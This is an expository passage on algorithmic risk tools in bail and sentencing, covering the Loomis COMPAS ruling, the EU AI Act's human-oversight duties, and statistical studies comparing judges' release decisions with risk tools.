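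The ruling allows judges to consider the scores within limits. They may not use them to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. Nor may a score be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. On accuracy, any sentencing report that includes a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that:

- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
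- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study of how well it works in Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised the question of whether it classifies too many minority offenders as high risk;
- somebody must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.

These warnings reflect mixed evidence. A New York study had found COMPAS's accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found it reliable, although its violence scale fell short of the usual standard. Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica had reported that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe disputed this finding. The justices wrote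 that they were in no position to judge the science.

The warning that some studies suggest scores run too high for Black defendants gives the sentencing judge no way to decide whether to discount a Black defendant's 8 to a 7, to a 5, or not at all. The ban on determinative use is just as hard to apply. The score changes nothing in a clear case but may decide a close one, and then it has determined the result even though the judge can name other factors. The trial judge's assurance that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score protected the ruling on appeal, but it also suggests that COMPAS contributed nothing to the decision.

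Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, wrote separately to insist that judges who consider a risk score set out "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. This would at least let an appeal court see how useful the judge found the score. *Loomis* governs only Wisconsin's courts and concerns sentencing rather than bail. Other states had already taken different approaches, including Kentucky, which required sentencing judges to consider a risk and needs assessment.

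### What European law will require

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires human oversight of all systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of these systems, in Annex III, includes AI that courts use to help research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to particular facts. A tool that advises a judge on bail would seem to qualify. The Act's preamble excludes purely ancillary work, such as removing names from published judgments. Under the preamble, the final decision must remain with a human.

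Providers can also avoid the high-risk label for a listed system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. They must still register it in a public EU database. An attempt to abolish this duty failed this year, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*. A defendant's risk score is unlikely to qualify for this exemption because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. A separate provision bans AI that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, so a score that predicts new arrests might be illegal even with human oversight.

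It is less clear whether a simple points table counts as AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written entirely by people. A clerk could add up Ellis's points by hand, but the weights appear to come from a statistical model. European courts may have to decide which of these facts matters more.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They need the power to disregard or reverse a result and to stop the system. Ellis's judge would need to know that Ellis's scores describe groups of released defendants,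 and how often those groups miss court.

A separate rule requires the organisation using the system, in this case the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The rule doesn't require the overseer to be the judge who decides the case.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that this date covers the administration of justice. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The new date is fixed, even if the standards are late again. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the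 amendment kept the duty to make sure overseers are competent.

Systems already on the market by December 2027 come under the rules only if somebody significantly changes their design afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if nobody changes them. The original Act set that deadline at 2 August 2030. A court that buys a tool early could therefore use it for some time before the oversight rules apply.

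### Old problems in new places

Discretion can bring back the inconsistency that the tool was supposed to reduce. Lawyers describe this as a choice between rules, which are predictable but crude, and standards, which adapt to the case but vary with whoever applies them. Before the 2019 settlement, Harris County used a rigid bail schedule that tied release to the ability to pay, and many poor defendants stayed in jail. The reforms gave magistrates more discretion over the more serious misdemeanours, which allowed the disagreement that Manchanda and colleagues found.

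A risk tool with a human override can still lead to inconsistent decisions. If one judge accepts hospital letters and the next does not, two defendants with identical scores and letters will get different orders. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which describes a doctoral project at two Dutch universities, warns that uneven use of discretion could distribute individual justice unequally and cancel any gain in consistency. The printed score might make the problem harder to notice, because every file would contain a score in the same format.

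Some defendants can also bring unrecorded facts to court more easily than others. Ellis's letter helps him only if he kept it, his lawyer had time to ask about the missed hearing, and someone brought it to court. A defendant with a paid lawyer and an organised family is more likely to manage this than someone who was sleeping in a car. This inequality, together with the racial difference in Virginia judges' departures from sentencing advice, helps explain why some reformers would prefer fewer overrides.

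But consistency has little value if the rule is bad. The old bail schedule was consistent, and so is a tool that treats Ellis exactly like a man who skipped court to avoid a witness, though most people would call that result unfair to Ellis. The better objection to discretion is that its benefits may go to the wrong people, and courts seldom check whether they do.

### Can people do the job?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and found that they rest on an untested assumption about human ability. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials are free to depart from its advice, and some require the human contribution to be meaningful. In his view, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what any of these policies expect. They may accept bad advice,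 and when they do step in, they often override good advice.

In courts, judges who accept a tool's advice uncritically may be a smaller worry than judges who override it poorly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that decision aids have had a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which would be surprising if judges simply obeyed them. Poor overrides are harder to dismiss because the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had an uneven record. Green's claim about ability is probably too sweeping if it means that no judge can oversee a tool, but it is a sound warning against assuming that every judge can.

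Green also charges that oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable. An agency that could never get approval to sentence people with a secret, poorly tested algorithm may get it if a judge has the last word. If the judge cannot catch the algorithm's mistakes, the safeguard makes the tool easier to adopt without making it safer, and lets the vendor and the agency blame the judge when things go wrong. *Loomis* fits this description uncomfortably well, because the justices allowed a tool whose method was secret and which nobody had validated in Wisconsin, on condition that judges received warnings and did not let it decide the case.

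A defender of the ruling could answer that judges already guessed about risk without a tool, and that a flawed score with warnings may be better than intuition. The justices made a similar point when they worried about decisions based on a judge's hunch or an officer's habit. This is a fair reply, but the court had no evidence of whether Wisconsin judges decided better with COMPAS than without it.

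Green would require that evidence in advance. He proposes a shift from human oversight to what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirical support for any human oversight it planned. Second, the public would review the agency's justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the tool without approval. For example, if Multnomah County wanted to rely on judges to correct the PSA, it would have to show that they tend to correct it in the right direction.

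Such evidence is hard to gather because the trial runs involve people's liberty, a problem that AlgoSoc also raises. The Utah trial shows that it can be done, but a small county could hardly run its own trial, and results from elsewhere might not apply there. Green's test would probably slow the adoption of good tools as well as bad ones. Whether that delay is justified depends partly on how badly judges do without the tools.

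### Oversight beyond the single case

The European rules raise the same question about ability more specifically, because a court may appoint the deciding judge as overseer. Isabella Banks's *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) examines the duties, skills, motives and biases that judges would bring to that role. One concern is selective adherence, where judges follow advice that matches what they already believe and ignore advice that doesn't. A judge who did this could look independent in every case and still gain nothing from the tool. Banks concludes that overseeing a high-risk system is too big a task for these judges alone, and proposes another way to involve judges, arguing that it would satisfy the Act and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

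Under the fourth *Loomis* warning, somebody must keep monitoring the tool, but a sentencing judge has neither the data nor the time to do it. Ellis's judge can spot a warrant that belongs to someone else, but no judge could tell from a morning's hearings that the missing-court score works worse for felony defendants in Multnomah County than for others. Lovins and Magnuson needed thousands of closed cases to find that out. If a tool overstated the risk for every 21-year-old by ten percentage points, the score in each file would still look normal.

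*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) questions whether responsibility should rest with judges alone, because they may not fully control the systems they use. It recommends dedicated oversight bodies that would combine human involvement in designing the systems with human review. Such a body could compare predicted with actual outcomes across a whole court, check whether overrides favour one group, and order changes to a tool or withdraw it. In Green's scheme, by contrast, the main check comes before adoption and ends with a public decision.

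These bodies would create new problems. If the ministry that bought the tool also appointed its overseers, they might be slow to find fault with it. If the overseers could discipline judges for departing from the score too often, they would threaten judicial independence. Including judges on the body would reduce that threat, but it might make the body too lenient with colleagues whose overrides turn out badly.

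When Ellis's lawyer produces the hospital letter, the judge has to deal with it in the few minutes available, with no oversight body in the room. The body could find out later whether defendants with such letters tend to come back to court, and tell judges how much weight to give the letters, but only if someone had recorded that they existed.

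## How researchers measure the value of facts nobody recorded

To learn whether the facts judges add improve their decisions, an oversight body would probably start with the court's closed cases. It could compare the people the judge released with the people a formula would have released, and count the missed hearings. But the count would be incomplete, because defendants held in jail can't show whether they would have missed a hearing if released.

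### Outcomes that nobody sees

In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with identical records, 50 have relatives in the courtroom who promise to get them to their hearings, but nobody enters this in the database. The judge releases those 50 and jails the rest. Five of the released defendants, or 10%, miss court. If the judge had released the other 50 too, 20 of them, or 40%, would have missed court, so the true rate for all 100 is 25%.

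A model trained on this court's data can learn only from the 50 released defendants, so it predicts 10% for everyone with that record. A county that trusted the model and released all 100 would expect 10 missed hearings and get 25. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's choices determine which outcomes ("labels", in machine learning) the data contain. Let *Y* = 1 mean missing court, *X* the recorded facts and *D* = 1 release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the model estimates *P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the risk among people a judge chose to release. The county needs *P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the risk among everyone with that record.

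The same gap distorts any comparison between the judge and the model. The judge jailed the riskier half of the defendants, but the decision looks needlessly harsh because the records put those 50 people's risk at only 10%. The records would look the same if relatives made no difference, all 100 defendants had a 10% risk, and the judge had picked 50 of them arbitrarily. No number of additional cases from the same judge would show which explanation was true.

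Missing outcomes can reverse a model's ranking of defendants. In *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018) imagine a model that uses only each defendant's age. The judge also sees gender and demands bail only from young men, the riskiest group. The young defendants released without bail are therefore all women. Only 5% of them miss court, compared with 10% of old defendants, so the model ranks old defendants as riskier. When half of the young defendants are men, that ranking is wrong if the men's risk exceeds 15%.

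Some researchers accept the problem as a limitation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the state's sentencing tool. They assumed that imprisoned offenders would have reoffended at the same rate as released offenders with the same score. In the simulation, imprisonment fell and reoffending rose slightly. The true increase in reoffending would have been larger if judges had tended to imprison the riskier offenders among those with the same score.

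### Aims that the outcome leaves out

Even with complete outcome data, researchers could not be sure how well judges predict, because a judge may care about something the researchers did not count. Suppose a judge releases the mother of a two-year-old despite a 35% chance that she will miss court, and jails a man with a 20% chance because he threatened a witness. Researchers who counted only missed hearings would record two mistakes, even if the judge had predicted both risks perfectly.

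Judges may have aims that a study's outcome measure leaves out, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. Bail suits this research better than sentencing because the law gives judges fewer aims. New York's law, for example, required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court. Missed hearings are therefore a fair measure of what those judges were supposed to predict, though a judge may still have worried about a witness's safety.

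Laboratory experiments can avoid both difficulties. Researchers can choose cases with known outcomes and pay volunteers for accurate forecasts, so the volunteers have no reason to pursue another goal. In the experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, volunteers sometimes matched the algorithm and sometimes did worse. One of their better performances came in a study where researchers told them after each case whether they had been right, which judges seldom learn so quickly. However, these experiments cannot measure the value of unrecorded facts, because the volunteers read only the facts given to the algorithm.

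### Lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, which helps researchers learn about the people in jail. In New York City, the judge a defendant sees depends on who is sitting in that courtroom on that shift. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) checked whether assignment was roughly random by comparing the records of defendants seen by lenient and strict judges. If the records were similar, differences in the results should come from the judges.

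Suppose a second hundred defendants, with the same records and the same mix of family support, go to a more lenient judge. This judge releases 80 of them, made up of all 50 with relatives in court and 30 of the others. At the rates given above, 5 of the first group and 12 of the second miss court, for a total of 17. If everyone's risk had been 10%, only about 8 would have missed court. Researchers can therefore use the second judge's results to tell which of the two explanations about the first judge is true.

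They also put limits on how many of the strict judge's detainees would have missed court if released. Out of every hundred defendants, at least 17 would miss court if all were released. The maximum is 37, which assumes that all 20 people the lenient judge jailed would also have missed court. The strict judge's released defendants account for 5 of these, which leaves between 12 and 32 of the 50 in jail, or 24% to 64%. The true rate, 40%, is within that range. Even the lowest possible rate is more than twice the model's 10%, so the strict judge must have known something that the database left out.

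The calculation assumes that judges affect missed hearings only by deciding who goes home. If the lenient judge also ordered more text reminders, some of the difference would be due to the reminders. The method also fails for people whom every judge jails, because there are no outcomes showing whether they would have missed hearings if released. In New Hampshire, according to *Learning under selective labels*, people arrested for murder or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release.

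Besides testing individual judges, researchers can use random assignment to separate racial differences in risk from differences in treatment. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used it to estimate the average risk of pretrial misconduct for white and for Black defendants in New York City. With those estimates, they attributed two thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the release decisions.

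### The New York comparison

The founding comparison between judges and a model also comes from New York. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) covers cases from 2008 to 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig, who later reused the data, count about 1.46 million arrests in that period, 758,027 of which led to a decision about release. Many of the rest ended at the first hearing or began with a ticket to appear in court.

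Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The model used only facts the judges also had, such as the current charge and the criminal record, and it did not use race, ethnicity or gender. Like the model in the worked example, it could learn only from released defendants.

To compare the model fairly with the judges, the researchers used differences in the judges' leniency. They knew what had happened to the defendants whom lenient judges released, so they could use the model to select more people from that group to jail, starting with the highest predicted risk, and compare the result with what stricter judges achieved by jailing more people. The stricter judges had jailed their additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers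 had to test different assumptions about how much riskier they were than their recorded facts suggested.

In simulations, following the model could have cut crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, these gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities and held up when the researchers allowed for judges possibly favouring people with jobs or spouses.

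The judges made their worst errors with high-risk defendants, whom they tended to release if the current charge was minor. They also treated low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Judges may give the charge too much weight as a predictor. Some may also have wanted to be tough on serious charges whatever the risk, which would raise the problem of omitted aims again.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions. When they used its predictions to decide whom to release, crime fell more than it did under the real judges. In the notation used earlier, a real judge's forecast is *g*(*X*, *U*, ε), where *U* stands for useful unrecorded facts and ε for noise. The model keeps the judges' usual response to *X* but leaves out *U* and ε. If *U* had improved the decisions more than ε harmed them, leaving out both would have made the decisions worse.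 They improved, so the researchers concluded that the judges' inconsistency did more harm than their private information did good.

That conclusion describes the net effect across the whole court, so it could be true even if hospital letters were very informative. The imitation judge was also trained on many judges' decisions, which averaged out their disagreements about recorded facts. If one judge holds a pending charge against Ellis and another ignores it, the imitation gives the charge some weight, but less than the first judge does. Some of the improvement may come from this averaging. A court could get that part of the improvement by agreeing on how to treat pending charges, and still let the judge read Ellis's letter.

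### Mistakes that unrecorded facts cannot excuse

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an alternative. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, instead tests whether any private information, and any aims within stated limits, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. A judge fails the test only if no such information and aims exist. Rambachan and Ludwig applied this method to the New York data.

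Suppose a judge jails some defendants with short records, and the comparison with lenient judges shows that at most 20% of them would have missed court. The same judge releases some defendants with long records, and 30% of those do miss court. The judge has released a riskier group than the one jailed. Hospital letters can't explain this, because the judge had already read any letters when deciding whom to jail.

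A difference in aims could still explain it, since the judge might have a reason to be lenient with the second group that has nothing to do with missed hearings. Researchers could justify any decision if they let the judge's aims depend on every fact in the file, so the test has to limit which facts those aims can depend on. Rambachan and Ludwig tried four versions of the test on the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, 243,118 in total.

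| Facts that may affect the judge's aims | Judges who failed | Judges who failed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because a test with a 5% error rate could flag about one of 25 faultless judges by chance. The lowest corrected figure, 20% (five judges), is the basis for the study's claim that at least 20% of these judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The bottom row is higher than the second even though it allows judges an extra excuse, possibly because the researchers sorted defendants into different risk groups for that version.

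The other 20 judges may also have predicted poorly, because the test misses every mistake, possibly many, that some imaginable private fact could excuse. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed hearings, at least 64% of the judges failed, but this is a less serious criticism of judges who were legally required to consider only flight risk.

Some failures could also be false alarms. Rambachan and Ludwig name family circumstances as a possible cause. A single father with a small child may be more likely to miss court because he has no babysitter, and a judge may release him anyway because jail would hurt the child. If enough of a judge's released defendants were like him, the judge would look bad at predicting who will miss court.

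The clearest mistakes involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest tenths of predicted risk. The judges who failed the test treated very safe and very risky defendants too much alike. When the researchers tested only the middle six tenths, every judge passed. That would make sense if extra facts help judges most when the record is ambiguous. But risk also varies less in the middle, so mistakes there would be harder to detect.

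In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the published article, a statistical rule that took over only where judges made systematic mistakes did better than the judges alone, but results were less clear when the rule made every decision. Rambachan and Ludwig found that, for most of the weights they tried placing on unnecessary detention, letting the rule make every decision improved on the judges who had failed the test. Over a substantial range of weights, though, it brought no improvement or made the worst plausible result worse.

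### How strong would a hidden fact have to be?

Many courts have too few judges for these comparisons or don't assign cases at random. In those courts, researchers can use sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much the results would change if the judge had seen an important fact missing from the data. Jung and colleagues trace the idea back at least to a 1959 study of smoking and lung cancer.

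In the simple version, researchers imagine a yes-or-no fact that only the judge can see. They choose how common it is, how much it raises the odds that the judge demands bail, and how much it raises the odds of missing court, with and without bail. They then recalculate the results for many combinations of these values and report the highest and lowest. Jung and colleagues tried hidden facts that applied to 10% to 90% of defendants and could double the odds of bail and of missing court, then facts that could triple them.

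Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a defendant with a 15% risk of missing court, doubling the odds raises the risk to 26%, and tripling them raises it to 35%. Family support in the worked example has a larger effect, because going from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by six. A researcher who assumed the odds could at most triple would conclude that at most 17.5% of the hundred defendants would miss court, well below the true 25%. The method's accuracy therefore depends on the guess about how much judges might know.

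Jung and colleagues developed a version that depends less on such guesses. It starts with loose assumptions about the hidden fact and uses the data to rule out values that do not fit. They applied it to 165,055 nonviolent cases from a large American city between 2010 and 2015. Judges there had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13% of all defendants missed court. The researchers considered rules that would require bail from everyone above a chosen level of predicted risk. Even allowing for a hidden fact, some of these rules would have released more people without bail and led to fewer missed hearings than the judges' decisions did.

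The range of possible results was wider for rules that differed more from what judges had been doing, because the data contained less direct evidence about those rules. For rules that released almost everyone, a standard model with no hidden fact predicted too few missed hearings, as in the worked example.

To check their method, Jung and colleagues created artificial data in which they knew every outcome. They then hid most of the recorded facts from the method, leaving only age, age and gender, or age, gender and the number of past missed hearings. The method's range included the true results each time, whereas the simple version often missed them. This is encouraging, but the artificial outcomes came from the same family of formulas that the method uses. The hidden facts were also things like charges and convictions, standing in for what a judge might learn in court, and a mother's promise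 to drive her son to court may not affect outcomes in the same way as a prior conviction.

The researchers also argue that hidden facts often distort a ranking less than they distort the risk percentages. If a model understates everyone's risk by the same proportion, the riskiest tenth of defendants will still be the same people. A county with enough staff to supervise only that tenth could use the ranking safely. The ranking would be wrong if judges' private knowledge mattered much more for one group than another, as it did for the young men in the example about age and gender.

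### Defendants who match on paper

Alur and colleagues have proposed a more direct test of whether an expert knows something that isn't in the data. For bail, the judge might write down a forecast for each defendant. Researchers would then pair defendants with the same recorded facts and check whether the forecasts still predict which of the two will miss court.

Suppose the judge gives Ellis a 15% chance of missing court and gives another man with the same record a 40% chance. If the judge knows nothing beyond the record, swapping the two numbers would not make the forecasts worse on average. In 20 such pairs where one man missed court and the other did not, this judge would give the higher number to the man who missed court about 10 times. The judge would get 16 or more pairs right by luck less than 1% of the time.

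This test works without random assignment or a guess about how strong a hidden fact might be, but it needs an outcome for both members of each pair. In a bail court, that limits it to released defendants, so it could miss a judge's best information if the judge uses it to decide whom to jail. Supervision can also make a correct forecast look wrong. If a judge correctly expects a man to forget his hearing and orders weekly phone calls, the calls may get him to court.

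Exact matches are also scarce. Rambachan and Ludwig calculated that, even if they reduced every recorded fact to a yes or no, their New York cases would fall into 134,062 combinations, with an average of 4.24 cases in each. A small county would have to use approximate matches. A judge might then appear to have private knowledge when the matched cases actually differed in their recorded facts.

A judge who passes the test has useful knowledge but may still use it badly. For example, the judge might know which of two men is likely to miss court but still jail both.

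### When the judge can see the score

The New York judges made their decisions without seeing the model's predictions. The simulated gains are estimates of what might have happened if the court had always followed the model. Rambachan and Ludwig describe full compliance as a thought exercise because they expect judges to keep the final decision.

A judge who could see the score might do better or worse than the simulation. If the model is most useful for very safe and very risky defendants, judges could follow it in those cases and rely on what they hear in court for the rest. The court might then do better than either the judges or the model alone. But a judge might just as easily reject a low score because the charge is serious, the kind of error Kleinberg and colleagues found, and much of the simulated gain would then disappear. Researchers can't tell which would happen from past decisions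 made without the score.

Seeing a score could also change what judges pay attention to. A judge who no longer has to work out the risk from the criminal record might have more time to ask Ellis about his missed hearing. Another might stop asking questions after seeing the score and never learn about the hospital letter. Both *U* and ε in the formula might therefore change, but the simulations hold them at their old values.

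The New York model also differs from the tools courts use, such as the PSA. It was a machine-learning system trained on a very large set of local cases, while the PSA adds up points for nine facts. The difference in accuracy may be smaller than these differences in design suggest. Rambachan and Ludwig's own model had an AUC of 0.69, within the range reviewers found for existing pretrial tools, though figures from different courts are only roughly comparable.

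The cases date from 2008 to 2013, before New York's 2019 reform restricted when judges can set bail, so judges now consider bail for a different group of defendants and have different options. To find out how a score affects their decisions, researchers would have to randomly choose the cases in which judges see it.

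## When bail judges override the score

Unlike the New York judges, bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city saw a risk score and a recommendation, which they could override for any reason. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 of these judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. They estimated that 90% of the judges made worse release decisions than the tool would have made alone, and that 10% made better ones. The 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same percentages.

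Every judge saw the score, so the study cannot show how they would have decided without it. It tests whether a judge with the tool does better than the tool alone, but complementarity also requires that the judge with the tool do better than the judge alone.

The city's tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone who scores a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, sometimes with check-ins by phone or in person. In the study's data, 12% of the people the tool recommended for release stayed in jail, and 54% of those it recommended for detention went home. The judges did pay attention to the tool, since release rates dropped by almost 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes to detention.

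The judge's report also contained facts the tool did not use, including race, gender, address, phone number and a detailed description of the charges. Pretrial staff could add aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness. Judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and public defenders offered only cursory information. Ellis's lawyer would have struggled to get a hospital letter read at such a hearing. The unrecorded information in this study therefore came mostly from what the judge could read on paper.

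The study also counts what happened to the defendant, which may differ from what the judge intended. A man who cannot pay his cash bail counts as detained even if the judge expected him to pay. Of the people who were released despite a recommendation to detain them, 82% were released on cash bail. Some of these overrides may depend more on the defendant's savings than on the judge's view of the risk.

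### Comparing at the same release rate

A judge who releases more people will usually release riskier ones, so comparing raw misconduct rates would make strict judges look skilful. Angelova and colleagues avoid this by comparing each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they imagine the tool releasing the 80% with the lowest scores for new arrest. The measure is

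gap = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate

where the misconduct rate is the percentage of released defendants who miss court or are arrested for a new offence. A positive gap means that the judge did worse than the tool.

If a judge and the tool each released 800 of 1,000 defendants, both would detain 200. The study estimates that the tool's misconduct rate at about that release rate is 13.0%, or 104 of the 800 people released. The average gap between the city's judges and the tool was 2.4 percentage points, so a judge with that gap would have a misconduct rate of 15.4%, or about 123 people. The judge's choices would lead to about 19 more cases of misconduct (800 × 0.024).

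A stricter judge might rank defendants by risk just as the tool does but want to release only 700. The tool would pick the same 700 at that release rate, so the gap is zero. This judge may override many recommendations without being any worse at prediction. A gap can arise only if the judge ranks defendants differently from the tool. The measure doesn't show whether 700 or 800 is the right number to release.

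### Filling in the missing outcomes

The 800 people the tool would release include some whose outcomes are missing because the judge jailed them. As in New York, assignment to judges was roughly random, so each judge saw people with about the same average risk once the researchers had adjusted for the shift and the time.

To estimate the tool's results, the researchers needed to know how many of the people it recommended releasing would commit misconduct if all of them were released. Some judges released nearly all of these people, so those judges' figures were almost complete, while others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, fitted a straight line to the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Nobody is missing at that rate, so the line's height there is an estimate of the whole group's average risk.

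The estimate was 13.8%, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. A standard error measures how far an estimate might be off by chance. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, here between about 12.2% and 15.4%. The researchers repeated the calculation with nine cut-off scores and joined the results into a curve. Five of the points are below, with standard errors in brackets.

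| Share of defendants the tool releases | Estimated misconduct rate among them |
|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% (0.7) |
| 79.9% | 13.0% (0.8) |
| 84.5% | 13.8% (0.8) |
| 92.1% | 14.2% (0.8) |
| 100% | 14.7% (1.0) |

The bottom row also gives the misconduct rate for releasing people at random. A random selection has the same average risk as the whole population, so the rate would be 14.7% whether the court released 70% of defendants or 95%.

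Without the random assignment, the data would have been almost useless for comparing the judges with the tool. The share of judges who did worse than the tool would have ranged from zero, if the researchers had assumed that every jailed defendant would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if they had assumed that none would have.

The straight line could still make the tool look better than it is. If the most lenient judges were also the best at spotting risk, the defendants they released would have unusually low misconduct rates, and the line would be too low at a 100% release rate. Angelova and colleagues report that the better judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, which is reassuring, but they identified those judges using the same lines.

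The estimate that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if everybody were released is the hardest to believe. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, so the estimate implies a rate of only about 9% among the jailed. Yet the tool had recommended detaining roughly four in ten of the jailed defendants, and 29% of the people judges released despite that recommendation committed misconduct. An alternative curve that gives more weight to the most lenient judges puts the overall rate at 13.5%, which implies a rate of only about 2% among the jailed. The standard error on the original estimate is large enough to allow a rate of about 20% among the jailed, which is easier to believe.

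The researchers conclude from the 14.7% that the city could have released everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, and had a lower misconduct rate than the 15.9% under its judges. The difference is too small, and depends too much on the line, to support such a policy.

The comparison between the judges and the tool is more reliable because less of the data is missing. Judges released 88% of the people the tool would have released, and about 14% of those committed misconduct. If the tool's advice had always been followed, the misconduct rate would have matched the judges' 15.9% only if the people jailed against that advice would have committed misconduct about 30% of the time, about twice the rate of those released in line with it. Spotting that much hidden risk from a short report would take impressive skill, and nothing else in the data suggests that most of these judges had it.

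### How the judges did

The average gap of 2.4 points has a standard error of 0.5, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The tool outperformed 90% of judges (standard error 6.1 points), and random release outperformed 69% (standard error 14.1 points). About six of the 62 judges, or 10%, beat the tool, but given the standard error, the true share could be anything from none to about a fifth.

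These percentages are adjusted for luck. Before the adjustment, about 76% of judges had a higher recorded misconduct rate than the tool, and 24% had a lower one. But a judge with only a hundred or so cases can get a good result by luck. Since the average judge did worse than the tool, a narrow win by a judge with few cases is more likely to be luck than skill. Adjusting for this statistically reduced the share of judges who beat the tool from 24% to 10%. A second method of adjustment gave 8%.

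The researchers reran the analysis many times with different definitions, groups of defendants and statistical methods. The table covers some of these versions and shows the percentage of judges who did worse in each, again with standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Worse than the tool | Worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 89.9 (6.1) | 69.2 (14.1) |
| Missed court dates only | 75.7 (6.5) | 20.2 (13.1) |
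| New arrests only | 88.8 (5.9) | 83.9 (12.3) |
| New violent arrests only | 93.7 (6.1) | 92.1 (12.7) |
| Defendants charged with a felony | 77.7 (6.4) | 14.2 (12.8) |
| Defendants charged with lesser offences | 80.5 (5.9) | 80.0 (10.8) |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97.4 (7.1) | 41.0 (16.4) |
| Curve favouring lenient judges | 97.6 (5.7) | 91.8 (15.9) |

In every version, at least three quarters of the judges did worse than the tool. The comparison with random release varies much more. Most judges did better than chance in felony cases and in predicting missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues write that most judges could have done better by flipping a coin, but that seems to describe decisions about lesser charges and predictions of new arrests.

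The researchers also built a machine-learning model from the same recorded facts as the city's points system. It lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points on average, and it outperformed 95% of judges. The judges' poor performance therefore does not depend on comparing them with a sophisticated algorithm.

Some judges seem to be consistently better than others. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and used the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each. A judge whose predicted gap was one point larger than a colleague's in the first half had a gap 0.69 points larger in the second (standard error 0.27). After an adjustment for noise, the correlation between the two periods was 0.64. This is good evidence that differences between judges are more than luck. It is weaker evidence that the best judges keep beating the tool, because a judge could rank near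 the top in both periods and still fall slightly short of the tool in each.

The researchers found no clear link between judges' performance and their experience, gender, race, party, law degree or past career as a prosecutor. Frequent overriding did not predict performance either. But former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group, with a standard error of 11.8, and their average gap was 2.5 points larger. The researchers tested eight characteristics, so one could stand out by chance, but the difference in the average gap is large enough to make that unlikely. They suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives, though they have no direct evidence for this.

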